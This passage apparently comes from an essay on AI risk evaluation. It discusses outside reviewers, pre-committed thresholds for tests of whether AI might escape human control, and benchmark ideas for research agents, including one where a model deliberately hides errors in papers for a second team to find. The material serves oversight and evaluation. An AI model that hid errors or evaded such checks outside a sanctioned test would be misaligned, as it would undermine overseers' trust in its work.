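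METR already provides outside disagreement, but the value of that disagreement depends on the reviewers' access and on what the developer has committed to. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control, and that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to verify or refute. Before testing a model, a developer could write down which results would count as crossing a threshold and which would change its conclusion. A dispute like the one over Anthropic's early warning threshold would then be easier to resolve. The developer could also give reviewers the raw records and let them publish without its approval, since readers cannot learn from an objection that the developer has blocked.

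Bowkis and colleagues propose ways to build anchors for this kind of research. One is to give agents the notes and code from a finished project whose results appeared after the model's training cutoff, and see whether they reach the right conclusion. Another is to have one team use a model to hide errors in a collection of papers while a second team tries to find them with AI assistance. The first method uses errors and discoveries from real research, so nobody has to invent realistic mistakes. But it can test agents only on questions that researchers have since answered, and those answers may contain errors the field has not yet found.
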